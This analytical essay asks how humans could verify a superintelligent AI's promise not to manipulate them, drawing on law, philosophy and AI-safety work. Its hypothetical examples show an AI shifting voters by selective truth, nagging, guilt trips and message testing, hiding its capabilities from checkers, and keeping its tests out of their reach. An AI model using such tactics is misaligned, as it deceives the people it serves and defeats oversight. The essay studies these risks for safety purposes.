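# Verifying that a superintelligent AI is not manipulating humans

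## The promise and the difficulty of checking it

A superintelligent AI is far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, including understanding and influencing people. Several writers on law, philosophy and AI safety have proposed that humans strike bargains with advanced AIs instead of relying only on control over them. Humans would want such a bargain to include a non-manipulation term, which is a promise that the AI will not manipulate them. Verifying an agreement means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether the other is keeping it. Arms inspectors do this by counting missiles, but it is much less clear what anyone would count to verify a non-manipulation term. Few authors have written on exactly that question, so most of the arguments come from neighbouring fields such as contract law, political science and the history of propaganda.

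Suppose a country has lived for twenty years with a superintelligent AI that promised at the start not to manipulate anyone. Since then it has run the hospitals' schedules, advised ministers, taught most of the children for part of each day and answered nearly everyone's questions. In the twentieth year the country votes by a wide margin to let it set the national budget, a power that voters at the start would have angrily refused it. People tell pollsters that they are content with the arrangement because the hospitals work, the advice has been good, and the ministers used to manage the budget badly.

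The same majority vote could have come about in two very different ways. People may have watched the AI do careful work for two decades, argued about it, and changed their minds for the reasons they now give. Or the AI may have spent those decades choosing which facts to mention to whom, which worries to soothe, and whose self-doubt to encourage, until a majority wanted what it had wanted for them. The ballots would be the same in both cases, and interviews with the voters would be nearly the same.

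### Bargains between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the fullest legal case for such bargains. It models humans and a capable AI with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Only the ordering of these numbers matters. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein propose to escape this dilemma by giving AIs the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a cancer cure for computing time, and the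 prospect of many more such trades would be worth more to both sides than a war.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) addresses superintelligence directly. It proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make it a crime to delete a digital agent and would give the agent ownership of its computing resources and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. In return, the agent would pay taxes, bear legal liability and obey the law. Each side would extend trust gradually, and humans would judge AIs roughly as they judge fellow citizens, by whether their conduct complies. That seems workable for most terms of a contract, but a ban on manipulation would be harder to check this way, because skilled manipulation may look like good advice from the outside.

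*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a narrower proposal. It concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are still too weak to take over, and suggests paying them to reveal their misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small trial of a similar idea. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time and the researchers paid, but the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to complain to Fish did.

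A superintelligent AI might not sign any agreement. Salib and Goldstein write mainly about AIs of moderate power, and they concede that an arbitrarily powerful one, which could win a war with trivial losses and had no use for human labour, would have no reason to cooperate. Redwood Research expects powerful AIs with ambitious goals to ignore the offer and try to take over. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of bargaining. In that model, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only while the AI needs what they supply, they can do it serious harm, or it cares about them. Mohseni thinks law doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to enforce it against the AI, and the outcome then depends on how much the enforcer cares about humans.

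Salib and Goldstein reply by pointing to comparative advantage. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, because its own computing time is worth more elsewhere. Humans might also have secured an agreement while they still had leverage, which is when Mohseni thinks they should seek commitments. Even if an AI did agree, humans would still need a way to tell whether it was keeping the agreement. An AI that intended to keep it would also need humans to have a way to check, if it wanted them to believe it.

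### Why this term matters more than the others

An agreement not to manipulate people cannot forbid all influence, because that would forbid conversation, so it has to separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. Persuasion offers people reasons and lets them judge for themselves. Coercion uses threats or force to leave people no acceptable way to refuse. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's judgment by other means, such as playing on guilt or hiding the purpose of a remark, though philosophers disagree about its exact boundaries.

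The political theorist Steven Lukes gave a reason to worry most about manipulation. Earlier theorists of power had looked at who wins open decisions and who keeps questions off the agenda. Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which he called "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power*, 2013). He was writing about power among humans. A superintelligent AI might talk privately with every citizen every day for twenty years, which no human has ever done.

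Suppose an agreement limits the AI to a tenth of the country's electricity. If it takes more, the meters show it and people object. But if the AI can change what people want, it doesn't need to break the limit, because people will eventually offer to raise it. The same goes for clauses about land, money, the courts or the right to switch the AI off, all of which last only as long as people want to keep them.

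Mohseni's model can be used to show how easy this route might be, although Mohseni does not use it that way. The model calculates human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of all resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gives a welfare of about 0.63. Welfare returns to that level whenever s times x equals 1, so an AI that makes humans' resources four times as productive can leave them a quarter of the total without making them worse off than before. The model takes people's preferences as given and defines them by what people reliably do. An AI that was free to alter preferences could leave people the same quarter, keep productivity at 1, and make them four times as easy to please. Anyone who inferred their welfare from their choices would still get 0.63.

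*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and notes that medical ethicists often count a patient's consent as informed only if the patient was not manipulated. If the same is true of electorates, a breach of the non-manipulation term would also cast doubt on the budget vote and on every amendment people had accepted since the breach began.

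A non-manipulation term may also be hard to enforce, because people who have been manipulated might not want to sue. This differs from the problem Salib and Goldstein identify with a bare pact in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, which no court could enforce because a breach would leave no one to bring a suit. After a breach of a non-manipulation term, the humans and the courts would still be there. For promises that humans cannot yet verify, Redwood Research proposes holding most of the AI's payment in escrow and judging its behaviour later, with better tools. That may work for a promise not to sabotage code, but the people judging whether an AI has manipulated anyone will have been talking to it in the meantime, so it could have manipulated them too.

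### What a report of contentment is worth

Checking is difficult for two reasons. First, people are likely to be content whether an AI has manipulated them skilfully or served them honestly and well for twenty years, so their contentment does little to show whether the AI kept its promise. Second, a preference does not show what caused it. A voter who wants the AI to set the budget probably has some reasons, but her wish could have come from watching the hospitals, from her sister, from getting older, or from ten years of well-placed remarks by the AI. A pollster can ask her which it was, but her answer will be a theory about her own mind, and psychologists have found ways to test how good such theories are.

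The first difficulty can be quantified. The diagnostic value of an observation is its probability if people are being manipulated divided by its probability if they are not. An observation with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way.

Take some invented figures. Before hearing from the pollsters, a checker puts the chance of manipulation at 10%. She thinks that 95% of manipulated populations would report contentment, and 90% of unmanipulated ones. Now imagine a thousand countries like hers. The AI has manipulated 100 of them, and 95 of those report contentment. Of the other 900, 810 do. That makes 905 contented countries, 95 of them manipulated, so on hearing that her own country is content she should revise her estimate to 95/905, or about 10.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

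P(manipulated | content) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

The diagnostic value is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so twenty years of apparent happiness raise her estimate that the AI is manipulative by only half a percentage point. The estimate rises because of the assumption that a skilled manipulator leaves slightly fewer people complaining than an honest AI does. If the two figures were swapped, her estimate would fall to about 9.5%, which is also too small a change to help her much.

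Repeating the survey adds little because the results are far from independent. Whatever made people content in the seventh year probably still makes them content in the eighth. If twenty annual surveys were independent pieces of evidence, her estimate would rise to about 25%.

The 10% is a guess, and much of the debate about bargaining with AIs amounts to a dispute over that figure. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AIs with legal rights could negotiate openly and would have less incentive to deceive or manipulate, which is a reason to start lower. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to start higher. It argues that humans keep promises partly because of emotions such as honour, and that it is a mistake to expect the same emotions in an AI. Neither argument makes the survey more informative. Checkers who disagreed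 before it still disagree about as much afterwards, since one who starts at 1% ends at about 1.1% and one who starts at 50% ends at about 51%.

An indicator is any observable measure offered as evidence of manipulation or of its absence. Contentment is a poor one. An indicator found in half of manipulated countries and in one in twenty of the rest would have a diagnostic value of 10, and seeing it would raise the checker's estimate of the probability of manipulation from 10% to about 53%. Any indicator proposed in place of contentment has to be judged by its diagnostic value, however impressive it looks on its own.

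The AI can also affect the result. In a different kind of check, humans test how capable an AI is and would halt it if they knew it was highly capable. Mohseni proves that if highly capable AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including those that care about humans. Someone who catches an AI hiding its ability therefore learns nothing about whether it is aligned with human interests. Checks for manipulation may well have the same problem. If an honest AI and a manipulative one both have reason to produce a reassuring sign, the sign doesn't help the checker tell them apart.

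### Five views and three points of evidence

Some hold that nobody can check compliance, because a sufficiently skilled manipulator could make every sign look as it would without manipulation. Others would study people's values, either to separate legitimate changes from those the AI induced improperly or to measure how far preferences have moved from what they would otherwise have been. Checkers could also study how people reason, and treat careful weighing of evidence and opposing views as a sign that their judgment is still their own. Courts have long inferred improper influence from a relationship by asking who depended on whom and who gained, and a checker could ask the same about humans and an AI. Some would examine the AI rather than the people.

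The choice among these views depends a good deal on whether people notice when they are being influenced. It also depends on whether covert influence, meaning influence whose workings or purpose its targets do not know and could not easily discover, tends to come to light eventually, and on whether anyone can keep the checkers free of the influence they are looking for.

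## Defining manipulation precisely enough for an agreement

Before anyone can check compliance with a non-manipulation term, the parties have to agree on what it forbids. Philosophers have argued over the definition of manipulation since the late 1970s without settling it. The parties have an easier task in one respect, because they can stipulate a definition. But a checker must be able to apply that definition to evidence, and few philosophers have written with that in mind.

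Nagging, guilt trips and selective truth make good tests for a draft clause. In the earlier example of a country deciding whether its AI should set the national budget, the AI could nag a voter who opposes the idea by raising the subject at the end of every conversation for a year. It could try to make her feel guilty by reminding her how patiently it helped her through her father's illness and asking whether she has ever really trusted it. Or it could tell her only true things, but mention every time ministers overspent and never the times its own forecasts were wrong. Most people would call all three manipulative.

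Selective truth can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose twenty facts bear on whether the AI would manage the budget well. Ten are favourable, and each of those is 1.2 times as likely to hold if the AI would do well as if it would do badly. The other ten point the opposite way with the same strength. The voter starts at 50%. One favourable fact takes her to about 55%, and if she treats the facts as independent, all ten take her to about 86%:

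1.2^10 / (1.2^10 + 1) ≈ 6.19 / 7.19 ≈ 0.86

The ten unfavourable facts would bring her back to 50%, but the AI never mentions them. Her only mistake is to assume that nobody selected the facts she heard. Anyone who checked the AI's ten statements one at a time would find that all of them are true.

### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

One traditional idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. A clause that took this literally would forbid only influence that never engages a person's deliberation, which is how people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would cover very little. Its entry begins with ten everyday tactics, including nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment, and none of them bypasses the target's reason completely. The AI could use all three test tactics on the voter without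 breaching the clause. A broader version would forbid all non-rational influence, but that would rule out graphic warnings about smoking and probably most ways of comforting the sick.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential alternative. They defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. A checker could apply this definition by asking voters what they know about how the AI influences them, then trying to find what they missed and noting how hard it was to find. The definition covers telling voters only selected truths, as long as they cannot easily discover the selection.

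Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging, because people notice nagging. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes the same point about peer pressure and guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees what is happening. According to *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), defenders of the definition could reply that an open guilt trip is really coercion, or that a manipulator only has to intend the influence to be hidden. If guilt trips are coercion, the parties could deal with them in a separate clause. Neither reply works well for nagging, though, because it is a stretch to call nagging coercion, and an AI that nagged openly would not be trying to hide anything.

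The word "easily" is also a problem, because what a voter can easily discover depends on how well the AI hides it. Under this definition, the best-hidden influence is the clearest breach and also the one a checker is least likely to find.

### Bad reasons, tricks and pressure

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that the doctor considers futile. Ninety percent of patients who have the treatment survive. The doctor tells her that 10% do not, and she decides against it. The statement is true, but its wording exploits a known bias, and the patient ends up acting against her firm view that she should try everything.

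Several philosophers define manipulation in a way that covers cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. To apply this definition, a checker has to know what the voter's reasons were. If they depend on her own values, the checker must reconstruct those values, which the AI may have been shaping for twenty years. If they are objective, the checker must decide whether the AI ought to set the budget, which is the question the country was voting on.

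Gorin also describes a harder case, in which someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks this person was manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to accept everything he said. If Gorin is right, a clause that covers only the quality of the AI's arguments would miss some manipulation. An AI could give ministers good advice for twenty years either honestly or to win their trust for a later lie, and the transcripts would look the same.

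Some readers will doubt that a person who gives only good advice has manipulated anyone. The parties could sensibly leave such conduct out of the clause and forbid lying instead, but a population that had received only good advice would have every reason to believe a lie if one came.

Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. The relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, so a checker needs to know what the AI itself considers true, relevant and fitting. A clause based on this account would cover selective truth-telling, because the AI draws attention away from things it knows to be relevant. It would also cover guilt trips if the AI thinks the guilt is excessive, but it would not obviously cover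 nagging.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 version of the trickery account adds that the target falls short in ways that typically do not serve her self-interest. This condition seems risky in an agreement with a superintelligent AI, because an AI that manipulated voters into accepting a well-run budget could argue in its defense that they were better off.

Other accounts define manipulation in terms of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. They counted this as manipulation because the pressure is real but too weak to be coercion. A clause against pressure would be the easiest to check, since reminders and reproaches appear in transcripts and people remember them. It would cover nagging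 and guilt trips but not selective truth-telling.

The parties could forbid both trickery and pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed a definition along these lines in 1978, in terms of deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the "or" doesn't explain what the two have in common. That matters to a philosopher, but a drafter can accept it because one agreement can forbid two unrelated things.

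Noggle (2025) tries to supply the missing explanation by arguing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. One clause would then cover all three test tactics. But a parent who buys a nagging child an ice cream may have correctly judged that ten minutes of peace was worth the money, in which case the nagging worked without inducing a mistake. A voter might likewise give in to the AI because she correctly judges that ending the pressure is worth it. Even if she did make a mistake, the checker would have to tell a lapse of will from a change of mind, and the voter herself may not know which it was.

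### Carelessness and blurred edges

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to care about. A persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person see the reasons, and would switch if it did not. A manipulator uses whatever works, even if that happens to be a good argument. This is how Klenk explains why a politician can be manipulative when he wins office with sound arguments for protecting the environment but cares nothing about it. Appeals to emotion need not be manipulative on this account, because emotions can also help people see reasons. Nor is an advertiser manipulative if his poster sets out a medicine's real benefits, even if he has no interest in its readers' lives.

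This definition covers the two-month plot, and it covers all three test tactics if the AI chose them only because they work. It may be too broad, since an AI that greeted people cheerfully because cheerful people cooperate more would be in breach. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate their young children and that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other, so the parties would need a list of exceptions. Klenk's wording also seems to count an honest failure as a breach, where the influencer believed that a method would reveal reasons and it did not. That fits badly with the idea of carelessness. A drafter could fix this by adding that the AI knew, or should have known, that its method would not inform anyone.

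In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks we call an influence manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a person like a mechanism. The resemblance is stronger when the influence exploits someone's psychological weak points, is concealed, has unwanted effects on the target, or involves conduct that people would not expect in the situation. No single set of features is necessary and sufficient, and many of them come in degrees.

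Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly where one begins. But parties to an agreement have to be able to decide whether someone has breached it. If they accepted Cohen's view, they would have to pick a cut-off, as legislators do with speed limits, or forbid particular tactics. Barnhill recommends something close to the second option for many purposes in applied ethics: identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

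A list of banned tactics is easy to apply, but a superintelligent AI that wanted to influence people would be far better than the drafters at finding tactics they hadn't thought of. The drafters could add a general ban on anything similar, which would narrow the gap but bring back the vagueness. A usable term probably needs both the list and the general ban, along with someone to judge borderline cases.

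The table shows which of the test tactics each definition would forbid.

| Definition | What a checker would have to observe | Nagging | Guilt trip | Selective truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Influence that never engaged the person's judgment | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | What people know, or could easily learn, about the influence | No | Usually not | Yes, if the selection is hard to discover |
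| Interference with responding to reasons | What the person's reasons were, and whether the AI meant to interfere | Unclear | Yes, if guilt distorts her judgment | Yes |
| Trickery | What the AI considers true, relevant and fitting | No | Yes, if the AI thinks the guilt excessive | Yes |
| Pressure | Reminders, reproaches and penalties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Induced mistakes | A faulty belief or emotion, or a lapse of will | Only if she acts against her better judgment | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced or overrides her judgment | Yes |
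| Carelessness about reasons | Why the AI chose its method | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Same | Same |
| No sharp boundary | How closely the conduct resembles clear cases | Matter of degree | Matter of degree | Matter of degree |

All these definitions mainly concern what the AI does to people's minds, but an AI could also get its way by changing their circumstances. Noggle retells Rudinow's story of a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. He climbs a water tower, and the police, concluding that he is suicidal, bring him back and ask the clinic to take him. The admitting officer had already heard his plan but now has little choice. Politicians do something similar when they redraw electoral districts or attach an unacceptable amendment to a popular bill. An AI that managed a legislature's calendar could schedule a budget vote for the week after a ministerial scandal.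 The parties would need a separate clause for this, which might be one of the easier ones to check because calendars, amendments and district boundaries are public.

### Looking at the AI or looking at the people

The choice of definition also determines whether a checker has to examine the AI's reasons or people's beliefs. A careless AI might pick every message purely for its effect on votes, yet leave voters well informed because full and fair information happens to work best on them. A conscientious AI might try hard to inform people but misjudge how they read its charts, leaving half the country with a false idea of what ministers spent. The careless AI would violate a clause about the AI's reasons for choosing its methods, while the conscientious one would not, given the repair suggested above. Under a clause about distorted beliefs, only the conscientious AI would be in violation.

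To catch the careless AI, a checker would have to find out why it said what it said. Interviewing voters would not help, because nothing is wrong with them. She could examine records of the AI's reasoning, or test which message it sends when a less informative one would win more votes than an informative one. Klenk suggests a broadly similar approach, using causal models to test whether an influencer turns to uninformative methods when informative ones are available. To catch the conscientious AI's error, the checker could test what voters know about public spending without examining the AI.

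Both kinds of inspection have problems. Jongepier and Klenk argue that no outcome is distinctive of manipulation, because many other things, including coercion, can damage a person's interests or autonomy. A checker can't tell what caused a false belief about spending, or a preference, by looking at it. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to define the effect more fully, counting influence as manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the person's "putative will". Noggle explains this as the decision she would have made without the influence. A checker can observe only the decision the voter actually made.

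A clause about the AI's state of mind has to specify whether manipulation requires conscious intent or something less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets more people to do something, such as vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a human used them, although nobody chose them for that reason. Some philosophers have loosened the requirement even for humans. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The woman makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to, and Manne thinks she may still be manipulating them.

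If the clause required a conscious intention to mislead, the AI could defend itself by disputing whether it had conscious intentions. The parties can avoid that argument by forbidding the conduct regardless of intent, as the law sometimes does when it holds a seller responsible for spoiled food whether or not the seller knew it was spoiled. But then the AI would be responsible for honest errors too, and it might reasonably want something in return for accepting that risk.

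An AI might also argue that it can't avoid influencing people, since it has to put some fact first and choose some words to describe a risk. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, have used this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The same reply works against the AI, but the checker still has to ask whether a particular choice of words was deliberate.

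### Rules already written for AI

Legislators and companies have had to choose some wording despite all this. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2025 the Act has provided for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

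The Act accepts either an aim or an effect, so a case doesn't have to depend on proof of intent. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, also interpret the ban as covering systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether the influence is transparent. But the test is demanding because all the conditions must be met. A regulator looking at the budget vote would have to show what the voters would otherwise have decided, and that significant harm followed or was likely. If the AI then ran the budget well, the case might fail for lack of harm alone, however the AI had won the vote. The Act also fines whoever supplies or uses the system, whereas in the agreement imagined here, the AI itself made the promise.

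The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more general legal right against manipulation in a 2025 book, and applied it to AI, deepfakes and "sludge" (deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something). Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for legal purposes if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate. This approach probably suits a drafter too, since philosophers' counterexamples rarely cast doubt on the clear cases. However, the right would still be of little use to manipulated people who did not want to sue.

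AI companies have written their own rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the model should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This combines bypassed reason with something close to Noggle's ideals for emotions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids the model to steer users to pursue its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering, so it addresses selective truth more directly than most of the philosophical definitions. A checker applying it would need to know whether the model had an agenda, which is again a question about the model's state of mind.

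Microsoft is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a draft code for its own models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The rule against hidden reasoning would help a checker find out why a model had chosen its words, though it doesn't prohibit manipulation itself.

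Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". This definition makes sense for deciding which models need extra safeguards. It would not work as a term of an agreement, because a superintelligent AI would have that ability from the start, whether or not it manipulated anyone.

All these company documents are instructions from a developer to its own model. A developer that finds a breach can retrain the model or withdraw it. Humans who have made an agreement with a superintelligent AI may have given up those options under the agreement or otherwise lost them.

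### The disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution also offers a simpler test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar limit on governments in their 2008 book *Nudge*, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls. They argued that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

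The test works well for selective truth. To pass it, the AI would have to be willing to tell the voter that it had mentioned the ministers' overspending and left out its own bad forecasts because it wanted her vote. Gorin's doctor would fail, because the doctor would not want to explain the choice of statistic to the patient. The man planning the lie would be willing to disclose any single piece of advice, but not his reason for giving it, so the clause should require the AI to disclose its purposes as well as its methods. The test also doesn't require anyone to decide what the voter's reasons were.

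A disclosure test does much less well against tactics that work in the open. An AI that nags has already disclosed what it is doing, and one that guilt-trips a user might say openly that it wants her to feel guilty, because she ought to. Jongepier and Klenk cite Barnhill's observation that people can know someone is making them feel guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. An agreement that relied on disclosure would need a separate clause against pressure.

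There would be false alarms too. An AI helping to plan a surprise party has to hide the plan from the guest of honour. A medical AI might steer a patient away from a surgeon because of another patient's confidential complaint, which it could not reveal. If the parties had a checker they trusted, they could allow the AI to disclose such cases to the checker instead of the person concerned.

A deeper problem is that an AI's willingness to disclose its influence depends on how it expects people to react. It might hide influence that would scandalise voters in the first year, then disclose the same influence willingly in the twentieth because voters had come to see it as good management. If the AI had made voters more tolerant, the disclosure test would get easier to pass as the manipulation went on.

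Willingness is also hard to observe, so a checker would do better to require actual disclosure and measure its effect. The philosopher Alan Strudler argued that influence is manipulative if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of it, which suggests an experiment. The checker picks some voters at random, tells them how the AI selected the facts they heard, and compares them with voters who have not been told. In the earlier example, a voter who heard about the ten missing facts should move from 86% back towards 50%. A large drop would be good evidence that the influence had depended on concealment. The absence of a drop would be only weak evidence against manipulation, because guilt and nagging can still work after they are disclosed, and a conviction that the AI has spent years reinforcing can persist.

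The experiment also needs an accurate description of the influence. An AI that chose among millions of possible phrasings might be able to say only that it predicted this one would do best. That would be true, but the voter would learn almost nothing from it. If the checker cannot work out for herself how the AI selected its facts, she has to ask the AI and once again rely on its answer.

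## The view that compliance cannot be checked

The most pessimistic view is that no evidence could ever show whether a superintelligent AI had kept an agreement not to manipulate humans. Hardly anyone has defended this claim about agreements specifically. The closest argument is in a short forum post from December 2018 by Wei Dai, an independent researcher known for work on cryptography and decision theory. Dai asked how people could protect their values from AIs in general, but someone checking for manipulation would face the same difficulties.

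### Values outside familiar situations

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier does well on pictures like those it was trained on but can fail badly on others, including adversarial examples, which are inputs people design to make it fail. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. People form their values in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their value judgments may be more or less random. For instance, a voter learns whom to trust with public money from experience of people who get tired, take bribes and lose elections. That experience may be little help in judging an AI that does none of those things.

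The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* offers some support. It describes a picture of a bear that a machine classifies as a truck after a small alteration, and argues that such alterations can affect people too. How people see pictures is only indirect evidence about how they form values, but it suggests that the weakness is not limited to machines.

An AI could push people outside the familiar range without meaning to. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent entertainment they could not resist. While sincerely helping someone work out what she wants, it would search through a great many arguments and might find one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. It could then breach the agreement while trying to keep it, like the conscientious AI whose charts misled people.

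One commenter objected that a well-meaning superintelligent AI would think of this problem itself and try hard to avoid it. Dai replied that the AI would face many choices it could not make without asking people what they wanted, and that asking might influence them. A very cautious AI would do little, and a less cautious one might corrupt people despite its efforts.

The same commenter asked how values could be mistaken at all, since there seems to be nothing but themselves to compare them with. On this view, a voter who has come to want the AI to set the budget has new values, and a checker has no error to find. Dai had no definitive answer but thought some values are more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child in familiar surroundings seems less arbitrary than one she holds because a cosmic ray hit her brain. The objection is weaker against a non-manipulation term than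 against Dai's broader worry, because the parties can forbid certain ways of changing people's values without deciding whether the new values are wrong. But the checker then has to find out how the values changed.

### Can reasoning catch what intuition misses?

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and the guest in Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, replied to Dai that the analogy with machines is weaker than it looks. He expected people's quick value judgments to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But he thought people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, which should help them notice when something is fooling their intuitions.

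Dai agreed that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But it often goes wrong in the short run, and perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there. People can check their reasoning and intuition against each other, since they feel confused when the two disagree, but sometimes both are wrong in the same direction. Dai thought this safeguard often works against human manipulators, though cults and Nazism show that it can fail. Dai doubted that it would work against anything much more capable.

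Shah accepted on balance that some arguments are persuasive but wrong, but added that human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. This is good evidence that reasoning copes with novelty, but weaker evidence that it copes with an opponent, because no one selects the facts a physicist sees in order to mislead her. The voter who heard only the ten favourable facts about the AI's budgeting reasoned correctly from them and still ended up at 86%.

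### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai's second worry was deliberate manipulation. Dai imagined a world of many AIs, some working for rival owners, in which each owner could gain by using AI to shift other people's values. A manipulator can clearly measure its success by checking whether the target now holds the desired value or has started to act on it, and an AI can learn quickly from such feedback.

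Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 messages in favour of letting it set the budget, and their effects on support vary at random with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it can test them on enough voters, it should find one that beats the average by a little over three points, without needing to know why that message works.

A defender has no comparable test. She can see that the winning message changed people's minds, but it may have done so because it was the clearest explanation of how the budget works. To train a detector, she would need many messages correctly labelled as manipulation or useful argument, and the labellers would have to rely on the same judgment that the manipulator had learned to exploit. Another participant in the discussion agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values.

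*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent AIs will never become robust against adversarial attack. They might then exploit each other constantly, deter each other with threats, or agree to modify themselves so that none of them exploits the rest. An agreement not to manipulate humans would be similar to the last of these, except that humans could do little to exploit the AI in return and could not rewrite their own minds to be safer. If superintelligent AIs could not defend themselves, humans would probably be even more vulnerable.

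Testing messages gives a manipulator an advantage, but it can also leave evidence. An AI that tried out 1,000 messages on real voters would have to send them and record the results. A checker with access to those records might discover the experiment even if she couldn't tell whether any single message was manipulative. The AI could avoid leaving such records by testing its messages on internal models of the voters, and the checker would then have to look for those models.

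People could also defend themselves by cutting off contact. As Dai points out, they would have to avoid other humans as well as the AI, since anyone might be repeating what an AI had told them. That would greatly harm their moral development, which depends on hearing from people who disagree with them. People who are sure their values need no improvement could block every message that might change them and, in their own view, lose nothing. Those who think they still have something to learn can't do that, so being open to good arguments leaves them more exposed to bad ones.

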